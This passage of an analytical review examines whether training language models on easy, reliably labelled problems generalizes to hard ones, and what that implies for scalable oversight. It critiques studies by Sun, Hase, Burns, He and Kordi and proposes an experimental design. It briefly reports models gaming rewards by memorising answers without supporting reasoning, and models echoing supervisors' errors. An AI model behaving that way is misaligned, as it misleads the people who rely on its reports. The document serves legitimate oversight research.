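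Majority voting does not use the reward model and gives 15, by three votes to two. Weighted voting adds up the products for each answer, which gives 1.22 for 12 and 0.69 for 15, so the result is 12. Best-of-n selects a single attempt. Sun and colleagues rank the attempts by their lowest step score, so here best-of-n selects attempt 1.

They also trained a reward model on both kinds of label. When people had labelled the steps, it did better than models trained on either kind alone. When a program had labelled the steps, adding outcome labels made no significant difference, probably because the program's step labels already depend on final answers, so the outcome labels added little new information.

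### The results on MATH500

The solvers were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematics model, and the test was MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from all five levels. For the 34-billion-parameter version, training on easy solutions alone worked nearly as well as training on all levels. When it wrote one solution per problem, it scored 32.2% after training on levels 1 to 3 and 35.4% after training on all levels. With a lower-quality set of training solutions, the scores were 24.8% and 25.6%.

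The best result, 52.5%, came from having the 34-billion-parameter model write 1,024 solutions per problem and using a reward model to choose the answer. The closest baselines in the paper's tables used majority voting over 256 solutions from a solver trained on easy problems, and scored 46.0% or 43.4% depending on the training data. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger number of solutions. But when Sun and colleagues compared the methods with equal numbers of solutions, weighted voting with the reward model consistently beat majority voting, by more on the harder problems.

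The other headline result, 34.0%, is for the smaller model after reinforcement learning, which trains the solver by rewarding better solutions. For hard problems, the reward came only from the process reward model trained on easy ones. As the abstract emphasises, this used human supervision only on easy problems, and even there people mainly supplied the problems and their reference answers. ChatGPT had written the training solutions, and a program had labelled the steps.

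The same model scored 28.8% before reinforcement learning, and an earlier method trained on all levels had scored 33.0%. A one-point lead on 500 problems is only five problems, which could easily be chance. The gain over the starting model is more convincing, but most of it is on easy problems:

| | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
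| After | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

These percentages correspond to 26 more correct answers, 23 on levels 1 to 3 and only 3 on levels 4 and 5. One of the training methods, iterative DPO, reached the same three scores with easy questions alone. When the researchers added the hard questions, its accuracy on levels 4 and 5 fell to 10.7%. The evidence that a judge trained on easy problems helps with hard ones is therefore much stronger for using the judge to choose among solutions than for using it to train a solver.

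The researchers made one exception to withholding the hard answers. They decided when to stop reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. This probably had only a small effect, but someone without hard labels could not have done it.

Sun and colleagues did not report the share of the supervision gap recovered, because a model trained only on easy problems sometimes beat one trained on all the problems, which puts the measure above 100%. They also found some transfer in programming. An outcome reward model trained on introductory exercises chose among 16 programs by Code Llama 34B, which raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%. On competition problems, the number solved rose only from 0 to 3 out of 100.

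### Unreliable labels for hard problems

A supervisor could instead label the hard problems and accept that many labels will be wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues studied this by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the experiments test whether the strong model can do better than the weak one. Easy-to-hard experiments, by contrast, use labels that are supposed to be reliable and test whether training on them also helps with harder problems.

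The two lines of work also use different baselines. Burns and colleagues measured improvement from the weak model's accuracy, while Hase and colleagues measured it from the strong model's accuracy without supervision. Suppose the weak model scores 40%, and the strong model scores 60% without any labels, 62% with the weak model's labels, and 65% with correct labels. Measured from the weak model's score, the strong model recovers 22 of 25 points, or 88%. Measured from its own unsupervised score, it recovers 2 of 5 points, or 40%. The first figure includes 20 points that the strong model could score without any labels. Theoretical work also relies on this existing ability. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), for example, assumes that the strong model learned something about the task during pre-training.

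He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, compared unreliable labels for hard problems with more reliable labels for easier ones. They started from 42,274 competition, entrance-exam and college-level problems with worked solutions, and proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini split each problem and its solution into two or three subtasks. In a small sample, solutions to the full problems had 13 steps on average and solutions to the subtasks had 6.
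2. Language models supplied wrong solutions to both the full problems and the subtasks.
3. The researchers replaced a chosen share of the correct solutions, from 0% to 100%, with wrong ones.
4. They trained a version of Llama 3 8B on either the full problems or the subtasks and tested it on five sets of hard problems.

Training on full problems gave better results than training on subtasks at every error rate. A model trained on full problems with wrong final answers in 90% of the solutions scored about 11 points higher on MATH than one trained on subtasks with 10% wrong. Varying the error rate of the full problems across the whole range changed MATH accuracy by 4.6 points.

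This seems to contradict Hase and colleagues, who found that easy questions were the better choice once 20% of the hard labels were wrong. But a wrong label in their test is just a wrong letter, while a wrong worked solution may contain one slip and a dozen good steps. It can also still show the model how to combine the parts of a long argument, which the subtasks leave out. Llama 3 may also have had less to learn from the subtasks because the researchers had already trained it on elementary problems and on MATH levels 1 to 3.

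### Errors in individual steps

To see how bad the wrong solutions were, He and colleagues read 60 of them from each of several "teacher" models and counted the wrong steps. They didn't count a step as wrong if it reasoned correctly from an earlier wrong number, so a solution that states 7 × 8 = 54 and makes no further mistakes has only one wrong step, however many later numbers are off.

In GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions, 11.7% of the steps were wrong. This makes the result for the training set with 90% wrong answers much less surprising, because nearly 90% of its steps were probably right.

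Solutions from other teachers were much less useful. With wrong final answers in about 90% of the solutions, the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions scored 44.8% on MATH, and the one trained on solutions from Command-R's August 2024 version, where 40% of the steps were wrong, scored 32.8%. The researchers saw a similar decline when they added subtasks to the training data:

| Teacher for the full problems | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps in wrong solutions | Score on MATH |
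|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 11.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| Command-R (March 2024) | about 90% | 62.6% | 24.6% |

He and colleagues conclude that the share of wrong steps matters more than the share of wrong answers. That is plausible, but they never varied the share of wrong steps alone. The teachers also differ in how clearly they write and how much they explain. The correct solutions mixed with GPT-4o-mini's wrong ones came from the original datasets, whereas the other teachers wrote their own. The source of the correct solutions can't explain everything, since a model trained entirely on GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions still beat the one trained on Llama 3 70B's solutions, 18% of which were right.

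The researchers also recommend training on hard problems together with their subtasks, but the evidence for this is weaker. When 50% of the hard solutions and 10% of the subtask solutions were wrong, adding the subtasks raised the score on MATH from 47.8% to 48.6%. When 20% of the hard solutions were wrong, adding the same subtasks lowered the score from 47.4% to 43.2%.

### Sorting problems by what models get wrong

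The strongest challenge to the 2024 results came from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated each question's Rasch difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets, two of them mathematical, and divided each dataset into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. The problems from MATH are all level 5, so even the easiest group of them is hard on the scale that Sun and colleagues used.

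They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time. Then they tested each model on the other nine groups and compared its accuracy with its score before fine-tuning.

The gains were largest on groups next to the training group and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest group helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half. Training on hard questions also often failed to help with easy ones, and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it made the models worse at them. On ARC, almost none of the training made a difference. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer, but the Llama models showed almost none.

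Any disadvantage of training on hard MATH problems may come partly from how the solutions are written. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions made every model worse, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions written by Qwen or Llama models. They could do this only where a model produced a correct solution, so the hardest groups probably kept more of the original solutions.

Wrong reference answers could have a similar effect in every dataset. A question with a wrong reference answer looks hard for models, so the hardest groups probably contain more such questions. A model trained on those groups would then learn from more wrong labels.

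### Why the results conflict

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | mostly human measures | results of thousands of models |
| Groups | two or three | ten |
| Main models | Llama 2 70B, base version | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, trained to follow instructions |
| Main training | eight or ten examples in the prompt | fine-tuning the whole model on one group |
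| Easy training compared with | hard training and no training | no training |

Kordi and colleagues attribute the difference in results mainly to how the problems were sorted. Their scores, which measure difficulty for models, had little or no correlation with most human measures of difficulty. For example, one high-school question in MMLU-Pro asks how many people a pollster must survey for a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error of 2.5%. The formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025² = 1,536.64, so the answer is 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the options. The question is in the hardest of the ten groups, and three large models got it wrong. If many high-school questions are hard for models, a prompt with "easy" high-school examples may contain problems from the whole range of model difficulty. In that case, Hase and colleagues tested something closer to training on a mixture of easy and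 hard problems.

The way problems are sorted by difficulty could explain much of the conflict over MMLU, but it can't explain all of it. Hase and colleagues also used one model-based measure of difficulty, and easy examples still recovered most of the gap. In Kordi and colleagues' experiment, the same groups of GSM8K problems gave moderate transfer in one model family and almost none in the other, so the model matters too.

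A few examples can help a base model like Llama 2 a lot, because direct questions often don't elicit what it has learned. The newer models had already learned to answer questions before the experiment, so easy examples had less to bring out. That may fully explain the ARC results. If neither easy nor hard training improves a model, the results show no transfer, but they don't show that hard training is better either. Kordi and colleagues didn't test their models on the group they had trained on, so the supervision gap recovered can't be calculated for their study.

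The training method may matter just as much. Putting ten examples in a prompt leaves a model's abilities intact, but fine-tuning all its parameters on a narrow set of questions can damage them, which would explain why some models ended up worse than they started. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) supports this explanation. It trained models on small problems about graphs (networks of points and lines) and tested them on larger ones. Every method it tried improved performance on the larger problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used.

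The most likely explanation is that human measures grouped together problems of very different difficulty for the models, and that Hase and colleagues also used a model and a method that made easy examples unusually effective. Researchers could separate these causes fairly simply by giving base models a few examples from each of the ten groups, then fine-tuning the same models on those groups. The newer results don't directly contradict Sun and colleagues' main finding, because Kordi and colleagues trained solvers, not judges.

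### Reinforcement learning in 2026

More recent experiments often use reinforcement learning, which needs a reward instead of a worked solution. Models trained this way sometimes need easy problems to learn to solve hard ones. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), models rewarded only for correct final answers failed to learn when they trained on hard problems alone. They learned to solve hard problems when the training set included simple ones, even if it contained no problems as complex as those they were tested on. They also failed to learn to solve hard problems when they trained only on very simple ones.

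An experiment on questions about charts seems to show the opposite. *Chart-RL* (2026) found that training on easy tasks slightly lowered scores on two benchmarks, from about 35.2 to 34.8 and from about 36.4 to 36.0. Training on hard tasks raised them to 41.1 and 40.6. Kordi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Pikus and colleagues in which the hardest examples gave the largest gains.

These results are compatible if "hard" means different things. The model in *Chart-RL* solved about 20% of the hard tasks at the start, so training could reinforce its successful attempts. Its accuracy on the easy tasks soon levelled off at about 90%, which left little to learn. If a model fails every attempt at a problem, all the attempts get the same reward, so training can't favour one over another. The most useful problems are probably those the model solves sometimes, however difficult people would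 rate them.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with few problems, noisy rewards, and rewards the model generated itself. Whether improvements carried over to new problems depended largely on the model's earlier training. Some models quickly reached high rewards by memorising answers, and their written reasoning didn't support those answers. Fine-tuning these models on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning restored their ability to generalise, while more reinforcement learning was unlikely to help.

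Judges have improved since Sun and colleagues' experiments, but hard problems can still distort their scores. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a solver with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is right. On hard problems, the judge still separated right answers from wrong ones well, and would score a random right answer above a random wrong one about 89% of the time. But its estimates were too high, averaging 28% when only 17% of the answers were right. The proposed remedy is to recalibrate the judge on about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems, so even this good judge would need some supervision on hard problems. The solver mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, and didn't learn to solve new ones.

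## Whether those experiments support claims about supervision

Hase and colleagues conclude from their results that the scalable oversight problem "may be easier than previously thought". Sun and colleagues call their method a promising path towards AI systems that go beyond what people can supervise. To get from test scores to conclusions like these, an argument needs roughly four premises:

1. People can reliably label the problems marked easy and cannot reliably label the ones marked hard.
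2. Moving from the easy problems to the hard ones therefore resembles moving from work that people can supervise to work that they cannot.
3. The reference answers show correctly how well the model does on the hard problems.
4. The result also holds for problems that nobody can label.

### Are the hard problems hard to label?

Every hard problem in these datasets already has an answer that people trust, because the researchers needed one to grade their models.

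A defender could reply that the experiments are about a less expert supervisor, such as an annotator with no mathematics degree, who would get many of the hard problems wrong. The exact limit of that person's ability may not matter, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with seven measures of hardness. The premise is close enough to true if at least one of those measures tracks which problems such a supervisor can label correctly.

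None of the seven difficulty measures directly captures how often people mislabel a question or how long they take. To show that the measures were meaningful, Hase and colleagues checked that Llama 2 did worse on the questions each one rated as harder, which is evidence about how hard the questions are for a model to solve. The measure based on four small models comes closest to capturing labelling error, since a model that gives the right answer a low probability would probably mislabel the question. But this applies only to supervisors who resemble those models and who answer every question themselves instead of checking a solution.

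Agreement between the seven measures is less reassuring because a bad measure would probably give a high figure for the supervision gap recovered. If a measure had nothing to do with how hard questions are to label, its easy and hard groups would contain the same mixture of questions that people can and cannot label. Training on either group would then help about equally if labelling difficulty were what limited generalization, and the gap recovered would be close to 100%. So high figures on all seven measures could mean that models generalize well, or that the measures don't track labelling difficulty. Such measures can also be erratic. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K, but −0.08 on MATH.

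Hase and colleagues had no measurements of labelling cost or error for individual questions. They assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label, and supported this by noting that their MMLU set has 1,143 high-school questions and 603 college ones. Those counts are little evidence of how long anyone took to label the questions. They also assumed that the error rate doubles on hard questions, citing estimates that experts get 89.8% right on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Those are averages for two datasets, so they don't show which MMLU questions people get wrong.

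The other half of the premise, that people label easy problems reliably, is also an assumption, as Sun and colleagues say in a footnote. The assumption is reasonable for short competition problems with a numerical answer, but less so for proofs, since mathematicians can disagree about an argument in elementary calculus.

### Learning what is true or what people think

Even if people could label all the easy problems and none of the hard ones, the experiments might leave out the most important change, from problems people answer correctly to problems they get wrong. A model trained on correct labels for easy problems could learn to give the right answer or to give the answer a person would give. These are also the same on the experiments' hard problems, because people supplied or approved the reference answers. A model that had learned to predict people's answers could therefore get full marks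 on the hard set and still repeat people's mistakes on problems beyond it.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) worry that their own experiments may not apply to future models, which may be very good at predicting what people will say. Training on human labels could bring out that ability instead of what the models know. The researchers tested an extreme version of this by adding the weak supervisor's verdict to every question, so that the strong model could copy it. With ordinary fine-tuning, the strong model had recovered about 20% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, but it recovered only 0.2% when the question included the verdict. With a method that also encourages the strong model to trust its own confident predictions, recovery fell from about 80% to under 5%.

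The training labels in the easy-to-hard experiments are supposed to be correct, which counts in the experiments' favour because the model has few mistakes to copy. Burns and colleagues also found that, without the added verdicts, their largest models copied the supervisor's mistakes less than smaller ones did.

But correct labels on easy problems may not be enough to make a model follow the truth on harder ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it and several methods that need no labels to pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem. When the prompt said that somebody agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. On a set of political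 claims, the probe's outputs matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth, even when the prompt asked about truth.

Judging word problems or political claims is very different from comparing two numbers, and the model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to judge without first writing out any reasoning. A current reasoning model trained on easy mathematics might do much better. High scores on ordinary test sets can't show whether it would, because in those sets the truth rarely conflicts with something else the model could follow.

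### What a score against the answer key measures

Answer keys contain mistakes, as the corrections to FrontierMath showed. A more serious problem is that a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, as about half of the Omni-MATH solutions that experts read did. A supervisor who needs sound arguments therefore can't rely on the score alone.

The supervision gap recovered is less vulnerable to errors in the answer key than a single score is, because it compares three scores marked with the same key. Suppose 10% of the answers in the key are wrong and no model ever gives one of those wrong answers. If the errors are spread evenly, all three scores fall to 90% of their true values. The numerator and denominator of the fraction then shrink by the same factor, so the result doesn't change. Faulty reasoning behind right answers also cancels out if it affects the same share of them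 in all three cases.

It doesn't cancel out if the training changes that share. Here are some invented results for 1,000 hard problems:

| Training | Right final answers | Share with sound reasoning | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 90% | 360 |
| Easy problems | 520 | 70% | 364 |
| Hard problems | 550 | 90% | 495 |

Easy training recovers 120 of the 150 extra solutions (80%) if we count correct final answers, but only 4 of 135 (3%) if we count sound solutions. I chose the numbers to make the difference large, but a similar difference could arise if a model trained on short solutions learned to skip steps in long ones and often still reached the right answer.

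Hase and colleagues' results for ARC and MMLU can't settle this, because the model picked an option without writing out its reasoning. For problems with written solutions, experts could read a random sample of the solutions that reached the right answer from each of the three models. This would take much less work than grading every solution, and would show whether the share with sound reasoning differs enough between the models to matter.

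### Problems that nobody can label

The main limitation of Hase and colleagues' study is that they could use only datasets that people had already labelled reliably. They warn that the results may therefore not hold at other levels of difficulty, especially for questions that almost no amount of human effort can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific questions.

The best reply depends on why easy examples help. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples may lead the model to use an internal representation of truth that would work on questions of any difficulty. If so, it shouldn't matter whether anyone could have labelled the question, as long as the model represents the correct answer internally.

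Burns and colleagues provide some evidence that weak labels can bring out knowledge a model learned without labels. They took an image model trained only on unlabelled pictures and trained a simple classifier on its activations, using labels from AlexNet, an older system that was right 56.6% of the time. The classifier reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for one trained on correct labels, so it closed about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and the classifier trained on correct labels.

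But people are good at recognising objects in pictures. Burns and colleagues also warn that their language models had probably been trained on many human answers to similar questions, which may have made what the models learned easier to elicit. For an unsolved problem, there may be no such answers, so anything a model has learned without them could be harder to elicit.

A supervisor also needs some way to tell when the model doesn't know the answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with political value judgments that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the solutions and middling scores to the value judgments. Every method they tested, including training on easy problems, scored the value judgments with nearly as much confidence as the solutions. The mixture is artificial, as they acknowledge, but the problem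 they point out is general, since a method can fail without anyone noticing when there are no correct labels.

Researchers could get closer to the real case by giving the model open problems and grading its answers after someone solves them. The model could not have read the solutions beforehand, but the test would leave out problems that stay unsolved, which may be the ones on which the model does worst.

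### Hard problems that need no generalization

Treating the difficulty of solving a problem as the difficulty of supervising its solution can make supervision look less promising than it is. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correctly labeled chess puzzles with low Elo ratings and tested them on puzzles rated 2,000 or more. The models did no better on the hard puzzles than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did slightly worse.

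Although this looks discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise hard tasks with labels for easy ones, a supervisor with a chess program doesn't need to rely on generalization from easy puzzles to hard ones. Chess programs are much stronger than people and can find the right move for a hard puzzle with little more computation than for an easy one, so the supervisor can train the model on hard puzzles directly. The same is true of hard integrals that a program can check.

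A hard test set may mix such problems with others that really are hard to supervise, and then the overall score can mislead in either direction. Suppose a set of 100 hard problems has 60 whose solutions are easy to check and 40 whose solutions are not. These invented results are for two models trained on easy problems:

| | Solved, easy to check (of 60) | Solved, hard to check (of 40) | Overall |
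|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 15 | 30 | 45% |
| Model 2 | 45 | 6 | 51% |

Model 2 has the higher overall score, but a supervisor can provide reliable training labels for the 60 checkable problems anyway. On the other 40, where the supervisor depends on generalization, Model 1 solves 75% and Model 2 solves 15%.

### Easy problems with wrong labels

The opposite mistake is to assume that labels are reliable because the problems are easy to solve. A supervisor may accept the 243-line proof even though it is missing a pattern. If the researchers treat all labels on easy problems as correct, its wrong label goes into the training set unnoticed.

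It is unclear how much harm such mistakes do. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, with measurable losses at 20% to 30%. Solutions to AIME problems also shortened from 1,343 tokens with clean labels to 932 when every label was wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that performance in most settings stayed close to the clean-label result when up to 30% of labels were wrong. On mathematics, a Qwen model tolerated 70% wrong labels, while a Llama model got worse at 50%. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, since a small loss can be both measurable and "close" to the clean result. Neither paper identifies an error rate that is safe for every model.

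The kind of error in the labels may matter as much as the number of errors. Burns and colleagues showed this by training simple classifiers on science questions. A classifier trained on randomly flipped labels was much more accurate than its labels, but one trained on equally accurate labels whose mistakes followed a pattern it could reproduce did little better than the supervisor. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but the model learns to repeat consistent ones.

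Checkers often make the same kinds of mistakes. AI verifiers tend to accept arguments that look plausible, and people can miss a gap when everything around it is correct. If a supervisor accepts every proof that says "clearly" at the difficult step, the model may learn to write "clearly" instead of proving the step, so even a fairly low error rate could badly distort what the model learns.

### A direct test

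Researchers could avoid both mistakes by measuring solving difficulty and supervision difficulty separately:

1. Choose a group of supervisors and the aids they may use. They could be mathematics graduates with a computer but no answer key.
2. Collect problems and solutions that experts or a proof assistant have already judged, so that the researchers know which solutions are correct.
3. Ask a second group of similar people to solve the problems, and record the solve rates.
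4. Give the supervisors a solution to each problem, sometimes correct and sometimes not. Let them check it or solve the problem themselves, and record their time and both kinds of error.
5. Divide the problems into four cells: easy or hard to solve, and easy or hard to supervise.
6. Train one copy of a model on problems that are easy in both ways, using the supervisors' labels. Train four other copies, one for each cell, on the same number of problems with correct labels. Test them all on problems that were not used for training.

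For each cell, the supervision gap recovered compares the copy trained on the supervisors' labels with the copy trained on that cell. These results are invented:

| To solve | To supervise | No training | Trained on supervisors' labels | Trained on this cell | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | easy | 60% | 79% | 80% | 95% |
| hard | easy | 20% | 38% | 40% | 90% |
| easy | hard | 50% | 68% | 70% | 90% |
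| hard | hard | 10% | 16% | 30% | 30% |

In this example, training on easy problems works well unless a problem is hard both to solve and to supervise. An ordinary experiment could easily miss that, because it sorts problems only by how hard they are to solve, which combines the second and fourth rows. If 80% of its hard problems were easy to supervise, easy training would add 15.6 points on average and hard training about 20. The researchers would report that easy training recovered 78% of the gap, although it recovered only 30% on the problems where the supervisor had no good alternative.

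Other results would call for different conclusions. Again, the percentages are invented:

| Easy to solve, easy to supervise | Hard to solve, easy to supervise | Easy to solve, hard to supervise | Hard to solve, hard to supervise | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 90% | 85% | Easy labels help almost everywhere, which would support the claims about supervision. |
| 95% | 40% | 90% | 35% | Solving difficulty limits generalization. Supervisors should label the hard problems that they can check. |
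| 95% | 90% | 40% | 35% | Supervision difficulty limits generalization, so sorting by solving difficulty hides much of the problem. |

The last pattern could occur if something about the problems, such as needing long solutions with many cases, caused trouble for both people and models. This could happen even though a model has no access to how long supervisors took or how often they were wrong. The researchers could test this explanation by comparing solutions of similar length.

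They should also train a copy on the supervisors' own labels for the problems that are hard in both ways. If those labels are often wrong but still help more than correct labels for easy problems, the supervisors should label the hard problems.

The main obstacle is the time needed to collect enough judgments. If supervisors misjudge 20% of the solutions to a problem, an estimate of that rate from five judgments has a typical error of 18 percentage points, and one from 20 judgments still has an error of about 9. Getting 20 judgments on each of 400 problems, at half an hour each, would take 4,000 hours. Researchers could reduce the time by dropping a problem once the first few judgments suggest that it is neither easy nor hard to supervise, since the test mainly needs clear cases.

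### Studies that did part of it

He and colleagues' comparison of full problems and subtasks was fairly close to this design. Changing the error rate moved the MATH score by up to 9.4 points for subtasks but only 4.6 for full problems. In this experiment, at least, label quality mattered more for the easy subtasks than for the hard full problems.

He and colleagues chose the error rates themselves and didn't measure which problems people would mislabel or how long people would take. Hase and colleagues' test with deliberately mislabelled questions has the same limitation.

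Burns and colleagues varied difficulty and label errors in separate experiments. In one, they used only correct labels and a fixed number of training questions, and accuracy generally rose when they allowed harder questions into the training set. In another, they kept the error rate fixed but changed which labels were wrong, for example by mislabeling the longest or the shortest questions, and the results varied widely. They write that it is unclear whether training on correct labels for easy problems or training on unreliable labels is the more relevant model of how people will supervise systems more capable than themselves.
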